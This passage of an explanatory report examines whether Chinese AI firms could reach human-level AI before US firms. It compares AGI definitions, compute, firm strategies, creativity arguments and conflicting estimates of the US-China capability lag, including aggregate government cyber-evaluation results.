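# Could Chinese AI firms reach human-level AI before US firms?

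## What does it mean for a Chinese firm to reach human-level AI first?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning, mathematics and programming. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Firms in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models. In a popular account of their rivalry, known as the race narrative, the two countries are competing to build human-level AI first, and the winner will gain a lasting advantage. Whether a Chinese firm could win depends on chips, people and money. It also depends on what counts as reaching human-level AI, which writers define in very different ways.

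### Where the finish line lies

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines human-level AI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert the institute surveyed in April and May 2026 expected such a system in 2050, assuming one arrives before 2100.

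*When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, is instead based on only four tasks. A single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It must score 90% on questions that require common sense to work out what a word refers to. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Metaculus later gave the question a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

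Because the occupational definition limits cost, a Chinese firm could be first to meet it even if a US firm had already passed the four tests. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens (fragments of text) for its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. DeepSeek, a Chinese firm, charged about $0.60 in November 2026, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek's model is weaker and these are prices per token, not per finished task. Still, if two firms had equally able systems, the one with the cheaper system might qualify years earlier. The definition also requires commercial availability, so a system that a laboratory kept for internal use would not count, however good it was. Metaculus, by contrast, accepts a credible public statement by the developer.

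Which country is first can also depend on whether the definition of human-level AI includes robotics. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours objects that a stricter Metaculus definition is too hard in including robotics and too easy in leaving out long projects and original scientific insight. A country with better robots but weaker research software could be first under that definition but not under one limited to office work.

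If human-level AI is defined loosely enough, a US firm may already have reached it first. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and "I think it might be about this model", as Live Science reports. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions and that good benchmark results do not establish general ability, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Astra seems to fall short of that standard, scoring 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows, according to Business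 Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch.

More test results may not end this dispute, because the same evidence can show that a firm has reached AGI under one definition but not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family that measures task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, including the approach of *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which applies the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Definitions based on economic value gave no clear result because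 evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The evidence was from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not cover Astra.

### How firms make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, software feeds the network vast amounts of text and code, has it predict the next fragment, and adjusts the parameters to make the right fragment more likely. The network learns a great deal this way, but it is not yet very useful for carrying out tasks.

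Post-training turns the pretrained model into a working system, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to favor whatever led to high scores. For programming problems, the score can come from running the code. This stage has grown quickly. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pretraining would fall from 67% to 7%.

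Researchers also run experiments throughout both stages. They try out designs at small scale because a failed large training run wastes months and a great deal of money.

All of this uses compute, the computing power that firms need to train, test and run models. A firm's compute depends on the number and quality of its chips and on how long they run. OpenAI says it trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at one site in Texas, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Chief*. US export controls are therefore important, because they restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

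Chips are only half of the sum, however. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and the two multiply:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

A firm with a fifth of its rival's compute must therefore use it five times as efficiently to match that rival. Researchers also need chips to find ways to improve efficiency. Qian argues that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese firms less free to test new ideas, which also makes those firms less attractive employers.

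Pretraining and post-training need different data. According to Qian, firms in both countries pretrain on much the same, mostly Western, internet; Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content. Post-training requires specialised material, such as expert solutions and practice environments, and China's industry for producing it is young. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Firms also need money to pay for chips, salaries and specialised data, and to survive expensive failures.

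### The firms

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with several other rich companies behind them. In China, dozens of firms produce competitive models, including unlikely ones such as the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan.

Chinese firms also release more open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American firms mostly keep their best models closed and sell access to them.

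| Firm | Origin and funding | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Began as a side project at a quantitative hedge fund | Open-weight |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up with outside investors; makes Kimi | Open-weight |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Spin-off from Tsinghua University with outside investors; makes GLM | Open-weight |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud revenue; makes Qwen | Mixed |
| Tencent | Revenue from games and the WeChat app; makes Hunyuan (Hy) | Mixed |
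| ByteDance | Revenue from TikTok and its Chinese apps | Mostly closed |
| OpenAI | Investors and paying users; makes GPT | Leading models closed |
| Anthropic | Investors and paying users; makes Claude | Closed |
| Google | Advertising and cloud revenue; makes Gemini | Leading models closed |
| Meta | Advertising revenue; makes Llama and Muse | Mixed |
| xAI | Investors and Elon Musk's other businesses; makes Grok | Mostly closed |

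The last column can change within a few months. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, making it the first of its top-tier models with open weights. OhmyNews reports that three months later Alibaba offered a preview of the successor, Qwen4-Max, only by monthly subscription and gave no plan to publish its weights. Tencent published the weights of a preview of its Hy4 model in August and promised to publish those of the finished version. It expects to earn more from cloud services and the WeChat ecosystem than from the model.

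Private investment in AI in 2025 was far larger in the United States ($285.9 billion) than in China ($12.4 billion), according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. The index warned that the Chinese figure is probably too low because it doesn't fully count state funds.

### A short chronology

In July 2017, China's State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US government imposed its first broad controls on exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and firms in both countries turned to large language models in earnest.

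Most observers had taken the American lead for granted for two years when, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that was more cost-effective than comparable American ones. According to Gul, the news wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US technology stocks.

Chinese firms released or previewed several models in the summer of 2026. Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June, and Gul reports that the company trained it without Nvidia hardware. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month and GLM-5.3 in August. In July Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world. Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth by 15 September, after new American releases, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

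### Catching up, overtaking and gaining more

Commentators who say that China is "winning" may mean that Chinese firms are catching up with US firms, that they will overtake them, or that China will gain more from AI whoever reaches human-level AI first. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

Chinese firms are catching up if the lag is shrinking, where the lag is the time between a US model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model reaching the same level. Showing this requires repeated measurements on the same scale. One common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Another is the Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head comparisons and in which only the difference between two ratings has meaning. One strong release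 is weak evidence of a trend, as Kimi K3's slide from third to ninth suggests. The measurements also disagree. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the gap at about 3%, the smallest on record, while in late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it might be growing to nine months.

Testing the claim that China will gain more requires figures on how many companies and governments adopt Chinese models, what they use them for, and how hard it would be to switch later. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a version of this argument in a Bloomberg piece summarised in ПРАЙМ's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026). He says Chinese firms are spreading cheap models across the developing world, and the United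 States could keep the best technology yet lose influence over much of the globe. If he is right, the race narrative is wrong to assume that whoever reaches human-level AI first will gain the most. But his argument gives no reason to expect a Chinese firm to get there first. Qian complains that people in the American debate treat an advantage in electricity or adoption as evidence of a coming Chinese lead in frontier capability.

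Overtaking is the hardest of the three to establish, and a shrinking gap is not enough to establish it. If the lag falls from 12 months to 9, then 7.5, then 6.75, and the drops keep halving, Chinese firms gain ground every year but never get within six months of US firms. There is reason to expect a pattern like this, because a follower can study proven methods and distil from a stronger model, and both advantages fade as it catches up. They can also fade earlier. Tom's Hardware links the gap's possible widening in late 2026 to tighter US rules on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation, although several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

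Percentage scores can also be misleading. If the best US model goes from 80% to 96% on a test while the best Chinese model goes from 60% to 92%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, but the Chinese model still makes twice as many mistakes as the US one.

Which firm gets there first also depends on when human-level AI is built. If Chinese firms are eight months behind and the lag shrinks by two months a year, they will catch up in four years. If a US firm builds human-level AI in two years, it will still be about four months ahead.

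Gul expects different Chinese firms to lead in different areas, as ByteDance has done with its video generator Seedance, and doubts that a single Chinese firm will overtake a single leader. That could make China formidable in the market, but it would not amount to human-level AI, which requires one system to combine these abilities. The Metaculus question excludes a set of separate specialised programs for that reason.

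However, a Chinese firm could overtake US firms without the lag visibly shrinking first. The lag measures progress along a path that both sides are following, so a firm that found a much better method might look well behind on every index until the month it released the result.

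## Why might more creative Chinese firms get there first?

There are four kinds of argument that a Chinese firm could be the first to find a much better method. Chinese rules might force firms to solve problems that US firms can ignore. Chinese scientists might be trying a wider range of methods. A shortage of chips might push engineers to be inventive, and some firms might be giving up imitation for original research.

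The people who make these arguments don't all expect a Chinese firm to win, and some of them mainly want to change US policy. Combined, and made as strong as possible, the arguments amount to this:

1. Today's method, which trains large language models with more and more compute, will stall before it produces human-level AI.
2. A Chinese firm will find the replacement before any US firm does.
3. The replacement will need so little compute that the Chinese firm can build human-level AI with it before US firms catch up.

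Therefore, a Chinese firm will reach human-level AI first.

Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together only about a 34% chance. A Chinese firm's overall chance would be higher, because it could also win with the current method. But the argument still depends heavily on its first and third premises, while most of its supporters' evidence concerns the second.

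### Rules that force invention

Marcus gave an early version of this argument in *How China might crush the West in the race to AGI*, apparently written in April 2023. He said that language models make things up and that developers can't get them to follow any set of values reliably. He thought neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules of reasoning, might fix both problems. But investors had little interest in it, and no Western law required firms to solve either problem.

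Chinese firms had less choice, because the government would ban chatbots that departed from the Communist Party's line. Marcus thought they might comply at first by using a lot of cheap manual labour, but would end up investing in neurosymbolic AI, which could put them ahead of the West. He compared this to the way environmental rules had spurred work on electric cars. He disliked the censorship, and was trying to persuade Western governments to set high standards of truthfulness for chatbots.

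The argument is weak where it moves from censorship to truthfulness. A censor wants a model to avoid certain statements, some of which are true. A firm can satisfy the censor with filters and refusals, without making the model more factually accurate. If these are enough, the firm has no reason to pay for a new kind of AI.

At least one leading Chinese firm, DeepSeek, does not seem to have taken the approach Marcus imagined. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates parts of an unofficial record of a May 2026 meeting with investors, which Liang has not confirmed. In it, he calls false output a product problem that better post-training can solve, and says it isn't a priority. He also says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data. That is closer to the manual labour Marcus mentioned than to neurosymbolic AI,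 although the labelling is meant to make the models more capable, not to please censors.

### Spreading the bets

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the United States relies too heavily on one method. According to the report, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, American companies with a financial interest in language models have drawn attention and money away from the alternatives, leaving the country with a "monoculture". If language models fall short, American developers may have little to fall back on.

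China also spends heavily on language models, but its government supports other approaches too, including brain-inspired AI and embodied AI. Brain-inspired AI copies features of the brain that ordinary neural networks leave out, such as neurons that communicate in timed pulses. Embodied AI learns by acting in an environment, often through a robot.

Several senior Chinese scientists have said that language models won't be enough to reach human-level AI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares China's progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He wants a system that sets its own tasks and follows built-in values. Hannas and colleagues suggest this appeals to the government partly because such a system would be easier to keep within the Party's ideology. Zhu's programme is the closest in their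 report to the route Marcus described.

This shows that China has alternatives to language models, but not that it has more than the United States or that they are doing better. Hannas and colleagues searched for papers by mainly Chinese authors that dealt with both general AI and language models. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic, and picked out 24 that addressed the models' weaknesses. They did not run a similar search for American papers. Many of the 24 also describe ways to improve language models rather than replace them, such as making them cheaper to adapt to new tasks.

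The official plans they cite also devote a lot of space to language models. In May 2023, Beijing's city government called for "exploring new paths" to general AI, including brain-inspired and embodied systems, but the other four items in that section of its plan concerned language models.

Zhu's institute may be looking for a replacement for language models, but the leading Chinese firms make them. Tang Jie, one of the critics Hannas and colleagues quote, founded Z.ai and also said that scaling "still has a long way to go". DeepSeek is even less interested in some of the alternatives. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 article in the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Liang considers world models, which learn to simulate an environment, irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence. He expects to turn to robots after AI has learned to improve itself.

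Hannas and colleagues compare the situation to solar power, where early state investment helped China make at least 75% of the world's panels. The comparison is better evidence that China can scale up a technology than that it can discover one. Solar panels already worked when China decided to dominate the industry, whereas nobody knows which alternative to language models will work, if any.

### Scarce chips

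DeepSeek's success shifted the argument from rules to chips. In January 2025, Marcus wrote in *Has China pulled ahead in the race for AI supremacy?* that the race was over for now and "the US didn't win". He meant that the two countries were converging on a tie, because he expected US firms to adopt DeepSeek's results and produce more of their own. He quoted the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who had argued in the *Financial Times* that US export controls had accidentally spurred Chinese innovation by making firms use their chips more efficiently.

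Marcus concluded that human-level AI would come first to the country that "best fosters true innovation", whether that was the United States, China or somewhere else less committed to language models. He also bet that neither country would get there by the end of 2027. His article supports the claim that originality will decide the race, but not the claim that China has more of it. His main example, DeepSeek, doesn't quite fit his theory, because it impressed him by building language models cheaply and he thought the way forward lay outside language models.

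Some Chinese researchers agree that scarcity has helped them. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that rich laboratories sometimes waste chips on training runs that turn out to be useless. He said poorer ones have to design their algorithms and computing systems together to save resources, and wondered whether "poverty forces change". His remarks appear in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translation of talks at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit held by Tsinghua University and Z.ai. Liang similarly says in The Low Down's transcript that US firms take cost less seriously because they don't have to economise.

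However, engineers who are short of chips have a strong reason to make known methods more efficient, but less opportunity to test new ones. Lin thought that US compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. He said that US firms put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute for "fulfilling delivery requirements" for existing products.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, and compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into. He may be right about the early stage, when a few people are trying things out on small models. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and checking takes more chips. ChinaTalk reports that even DeepSeek's researchers can pursue their own projects only while compute is available.

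Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom Marcus quotes, accepted that necessity might have led DeepSeek to some techniques sooner than US firms. But he argued that DeepSeek would still have benefited from more chips, and that OpenAI's larger supply was what let it move so quickly from its o1 reasoning model to o3. Chinese insiders seem to have reached a similar view. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China* reports that dozens of researchers and investors at a closed meeting on 26 January 2025 concluded that demand for compute remained strong and that no company had enough.

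### From imitation to original research

Liang has also argued that Chinese firms need to stop following others. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* notes that he gave two rare interviews to the Chinese outlet Waves. In the first, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he explained why his hedge fund had created a separate company for large models. In the second, from July 2024, he spoke much more explicitly about originality.

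In a Waves interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that people often described Chinese AI as one or two years behind, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". Unless that changed, he said, China would always be a follower. He thought Chinese firms had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people for research. Chips were also a problem. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result.

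Liang said that most Chinese firms were used to following, and that DeepSeek's latest model, which had surprised Silicon Valley, would have been "quite ordinary" among the innovations appearing in the United States every day. To change this, DeepSeek hired mostly recent graduates and let them use its chips without asking permission. One young researcher's personal interest led to a new design that made DeepSeek's models much cheaper to run. By 2026, Liang was telling investors that he tried to limit assigned tasks to half of his employees' working time and let them choose how to spend the rest.

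However, Chinese firms could get there first even if they aren't more original on average. Only one of them has to make the discovery, and DeepSeek might be the exception that does. The same is true of US firms, so the useful comparison is between the most original laboratories in each country.

The speakers at AGI-Next made that comparison, and it did not favour China. Yao Shunyu, a principal AI researcher at Tencent and formerly at OpenAI, said that people in China "still prefer to work on safer problems". Once someone has shown that something can be done, as with pretraining, Chinese teams are confident of working it out within months. They are less willing to take on a problem like continual learning, in which a model would keep learning from experience after training, because nobody knows whether it can be solved. Yao blamed the economic and business environment as well as culture. When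 the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method, Yao named OpenAI.

Yao did not think the difference was permanent. He pointed out that OpenAI started on this work in 2022 and Chinese firms in 2023, so some of the gap in understanding might close with time. He said that US laboratories may differ from one another more than they differ from Chinese ones. He praised DeepSeek for caring less about benchmark rankings than other Chinese firms do.

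Lin and Tang both saw more appetite for risk among younger researchers. Lin said Americans had been willing to fund early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, while rich people in China would have preferred something safe. He thought this was changing, although he considered even a 20% chance of a Chinese company leading within three to five years "very optimistic". Tang said China now had a group of smart people, mostly in their twenties and thirties, who dared to do very risky things. But he warned that China's success with open-weight models could be misleading, since most American models are closed, and he suspected the gap with the US "might still be widening".

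These remarks deserve some weight because the speakers had reasons to be more boastful. Lin said that guests at such an event weren't supposed to pour cold water over everything. But the speakers also had a reason to complain, since Tang was hoping for government help and the moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute. Still, three people who run or advise leading Chinese laboratories described an industry that is very good at improving on proven ideas and might become more adventurous, not one that is already more inventive than its American rival.

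### Will current methods stall?

If language models keep improving until they reach human level, nobody will need a replacement, and the advantage will stay with whoever is best at the current method. So the argument holds only if progress stalls, or at least slows enough for a firm with a new method to overtake.

There were some signs of a slowdown at the start of 2026. The moderator at AGI-Next said many people believed developers had captured 70–80% of the possible gains from pretraining. Tang said more reinforcement learning still helped, but not that much, and he worried that a firm could spend one or two billion on scaling for very little return. He therefore expected a new approach to emerge that year and hoped, without much confidence, that Z.ai would find it.

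Yao disagreed. He said that models for business use were improving "with no sign of slowing down", and that this required only larger pretraining and careful post-training on real tasks, not radical innovation. In May, according to The Low Down's transcript, Liang said that he saw no ceiling to the scaling of language models in either country. Liang is the founder most likely to be cited in support of the creativity argument, yet he appears to reject its first premise.

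American releases in 2026 fit Yao's view better than Tang's. They soon pushed Kimi K3 down the rankings, and Astra was strong enough to start a dispute about whether human-level AI had arrived. A stall looked more likely in January 2025 than it does now. Hannas and colleagues wrote that month that language models lacked a "reasoning engine" and that attempts to fix their reasoning were like a game of whack-a-mole. The shift of compute from pretraining to post-training also suggests that a slowdown in one stage doesn't have to stop overall progress.

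Progress could still stall later. Liang says that today's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are limited because they can't learn continually, and that nobody has found a way to make them. If continual learning is necessary for human-level AI and more training can't produce it, the first premise is true.

Even then, a Chinese firm wouldn't necessarily benefit. Yao expects this kind of learning to arrive gradually and thinks it has already begun. His example was Cursor, a US coding tool whose developer retrains its models every few hours on new data from users. If continual learning develops through many small steps like this, the firms with the most users and chips will be well placed to take them. Liang wants DeepSeek's next model to help build the one after it, but US firms can do the same with stronger models, so they may have better tools for getting past a stall.

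### Will the replacement need little compute?

A Chinese firm that discovers a better method must also be able to use it before its rivals do. Tang thinks important innovations come when investment is enormous and efficiency has become the bottleneck, so he expects the next advance to give more intelligence per unit of investment. That would help a firm with few chips.

A new training method would also help firms with more chips. Suppose a Chinese firm finds a new method and needs six months to train a human-level system on 10,000 chips. A US firm with 100,000 chips learns of the method after three months. If the work divides evenly among the chips, the US firm needs less than three weeks to train its system and finishes more than two months before the Chinese firm. To finish first, the Chinese firm would have to keep its method secret for almost the whole six months. The result changes only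 if extra chips don't speed up training much, or if US firms take a long time to copy the method.

The replacement might also run on a different kind of chip, which would make the large American stock of existing chips less useful. Some of the Chinese research that Hannas and colleagues collected explores this, and Lin suggested that Chinese firms could design the next generation of models and chips together. But he said this is hard. In 2021, Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still use the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, in three years, when a new chip would be ready. He couldn't tell them, and Alibaba missed the opportunity.

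Secrecy would be difficult for DeepSeek in particular. Liang told Waves that closed methods offer only temporary protection and that his company would not stop publishing its work. He believes openness earns the company respect and helps attract talented researchers. If DeepSeek found the replacement for today's language models, it might have to give up the openness that helped attract its researchers in order to stay ahead.

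## How far behind are Chinese models, and why do the measurements disagree?

A Chinese firm that discovered a better method would have less catching up to do if its models were already close to the best American ones. Some published figures from 2026 measure the gap in score and put it as low as 3%, while others measure it in time and put it as high as nine months. The two kinds of figure can't be compared directly, and researchers who use the same kind also disagree. By late 2026, most careful estimates of general ability put Chinese models four to eight months behind, and six or seven months was the most common estimate.

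### Gaps in score

Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% as of March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the ratings behind the figure: 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The difference is 39 points, and the standard Elo formula converts it into an expected win rate:

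expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

For 39 points, this comes to about 56%. If people compared the two models 100 times, they would prefer Claude's answer about 56 times.

The percentage gap means much less, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 to every rating without changing any expected win rate, and the gap would fall from 2.7% (39 points out of 1,464) to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%.

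Even the win rate only measures which answers people prefer. Either model may write a good recipe, and few voters will check a long program line by line. According to Heffernan, DeepSeek's R1 came within 5 Arena points of the top US models in February 2025. With a 5-point lead, a US model would be expected to win about 51% of comparisons, so voters had almost no overall preference between them.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg, compares the best Chinese and US scores on LiveBench, which tests models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. The gap was 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after averaging 10–15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In a report on 5 October, the firm's analyst Robert Lea put the gap at 3%. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows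 after DeepSeek gains* gives the two scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

A percentage gap makes more sense on LiveBench than on Arena, because LiveBench scores have a real zero. But DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so the gap is about 14% when measured by points lost. The comparison also depends on a single Chinese model. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, and Lea cautioned that such rankings shift.

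The following month, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of economically useful work, gave a very different result. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for the best US model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that in August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had both scored 60, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and Claude Opus 5 at 63.

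Most of the 13-point drop probably comes from a change in how Artificial Analysis scores models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be much weaker than Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis had added new tests, and Chinese models did slightly worse on them. One of these tests measures how often a model makes things up. US firms had also released stronger models, so part of the wider gap may be real, but we can't tell how much from the two sets of scores.

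The November gap works out to about 28%, compared with the 3% that Bloomberg Intelligence had reported less than eight weeks earlier. Recent figures from reputable firms could therefore be used to argue either that China had nearly caught up or that it was falling badly behind.

### From scores to months

A lag in months is easier to interpret. For every day since 2023, Epoch AI has calculated how long ago the leading US model last scored no higher than the current best Chinese model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The maximum came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The newest models in this analysis are from December 2025.

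The one-point allowance can shorten the measured lag considerably. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it had 147.1 points on the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026. The first Chinese model to beat that score was Kimi K2.5, released more than nine months after o3. But Kimi K2 Thinking had come within a point of o3 in November 2025, less than seven months after o3's release, so the allowance shortens the lag by more than two months. The allowance is reasonable, since most recent scores are uncertain by two points or more in either direction.

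In a separate analysis, Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones. This is close to a comparison between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average gap was 8 ECI points. Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so the gap should be worth about seven months:

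8 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 ≈ 7 months

Yet Epoch reports an average lag of four months, mainly because it uses a lenient test for catching up. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly draws new sets of benchmark results at random from the real ones and recalculates every model's score. An open-weight model counts as caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these trials, even if the closed model is probably better. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

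Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The first US model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 and which scored 153.5. Under the strict rule, Kimi was five months behind. Under the looser rule, it might count as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, a December model that scored 154.2. The first model clearly ahead of Kimi would then be one released on 5 February, and the lag would be two and a half months.

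The remaining difference, between six months and seven, probably arises because dividing by 14 points a year assumes that the frontier rises steadily. It actually jumps when a firm releases a better model and then stays flat until the next one, and Epoch starts counting only from the jump.

Both results are useful. The four-month figure is roughly how long the best closed models had been clearly ahead of the best open-weight one. The seven-month figure is how long the frontier would take, at its usual pace, to improve by the size of the gap.

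The open-weight figure also leaves out closed Chinese models. In May 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored about 2.6 points more than the best open-weight Chinese model. The frontier usually takes about two months to improve by that much.

### Government tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

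CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the answers, giving each field equal weight. CAISI then converts the abilities into Elo points, where 200 more points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

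Epoch's scores support that comparison. V4 Pro has 149.2 points on the ECI and GPT-5 has 150. But another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, came out four days before V4 Pro and scored 151 in the same September data. That was higher than any US model before Gemini 3 Pro, so China's lag on the day of V4 Pro's release was only about five months. CAISI and Epoch can therefore agree about V4 Pro but give different estimates of China's lag if they test different Chinese models.

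CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and found it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated the gap for cybersecurity alone. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the institute's finding that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. V4 Pro fell between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The gap was slightly longer on tasks that take many steps.

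Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what models can do. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared Kimi K3 with the US models that were best at cyber tasks. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best US models achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

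The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest US models did so in six and seven. The assessment was preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating came from the Chrome test alone.

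### Newer estimates

Figures from later in 2026 are mostly similar. Tom's Hardware reports that in September Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind, and that Epoch found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven.

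Much of this agreement probably comes from several writers using Epoch's data, so these shouldn't count as four separate confirmations. Heffernan attributes the six-and-a-half-month figure to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that analysed the ECI, and ChinaTalk builds on the institute's work.

### Easy tests and hard tests

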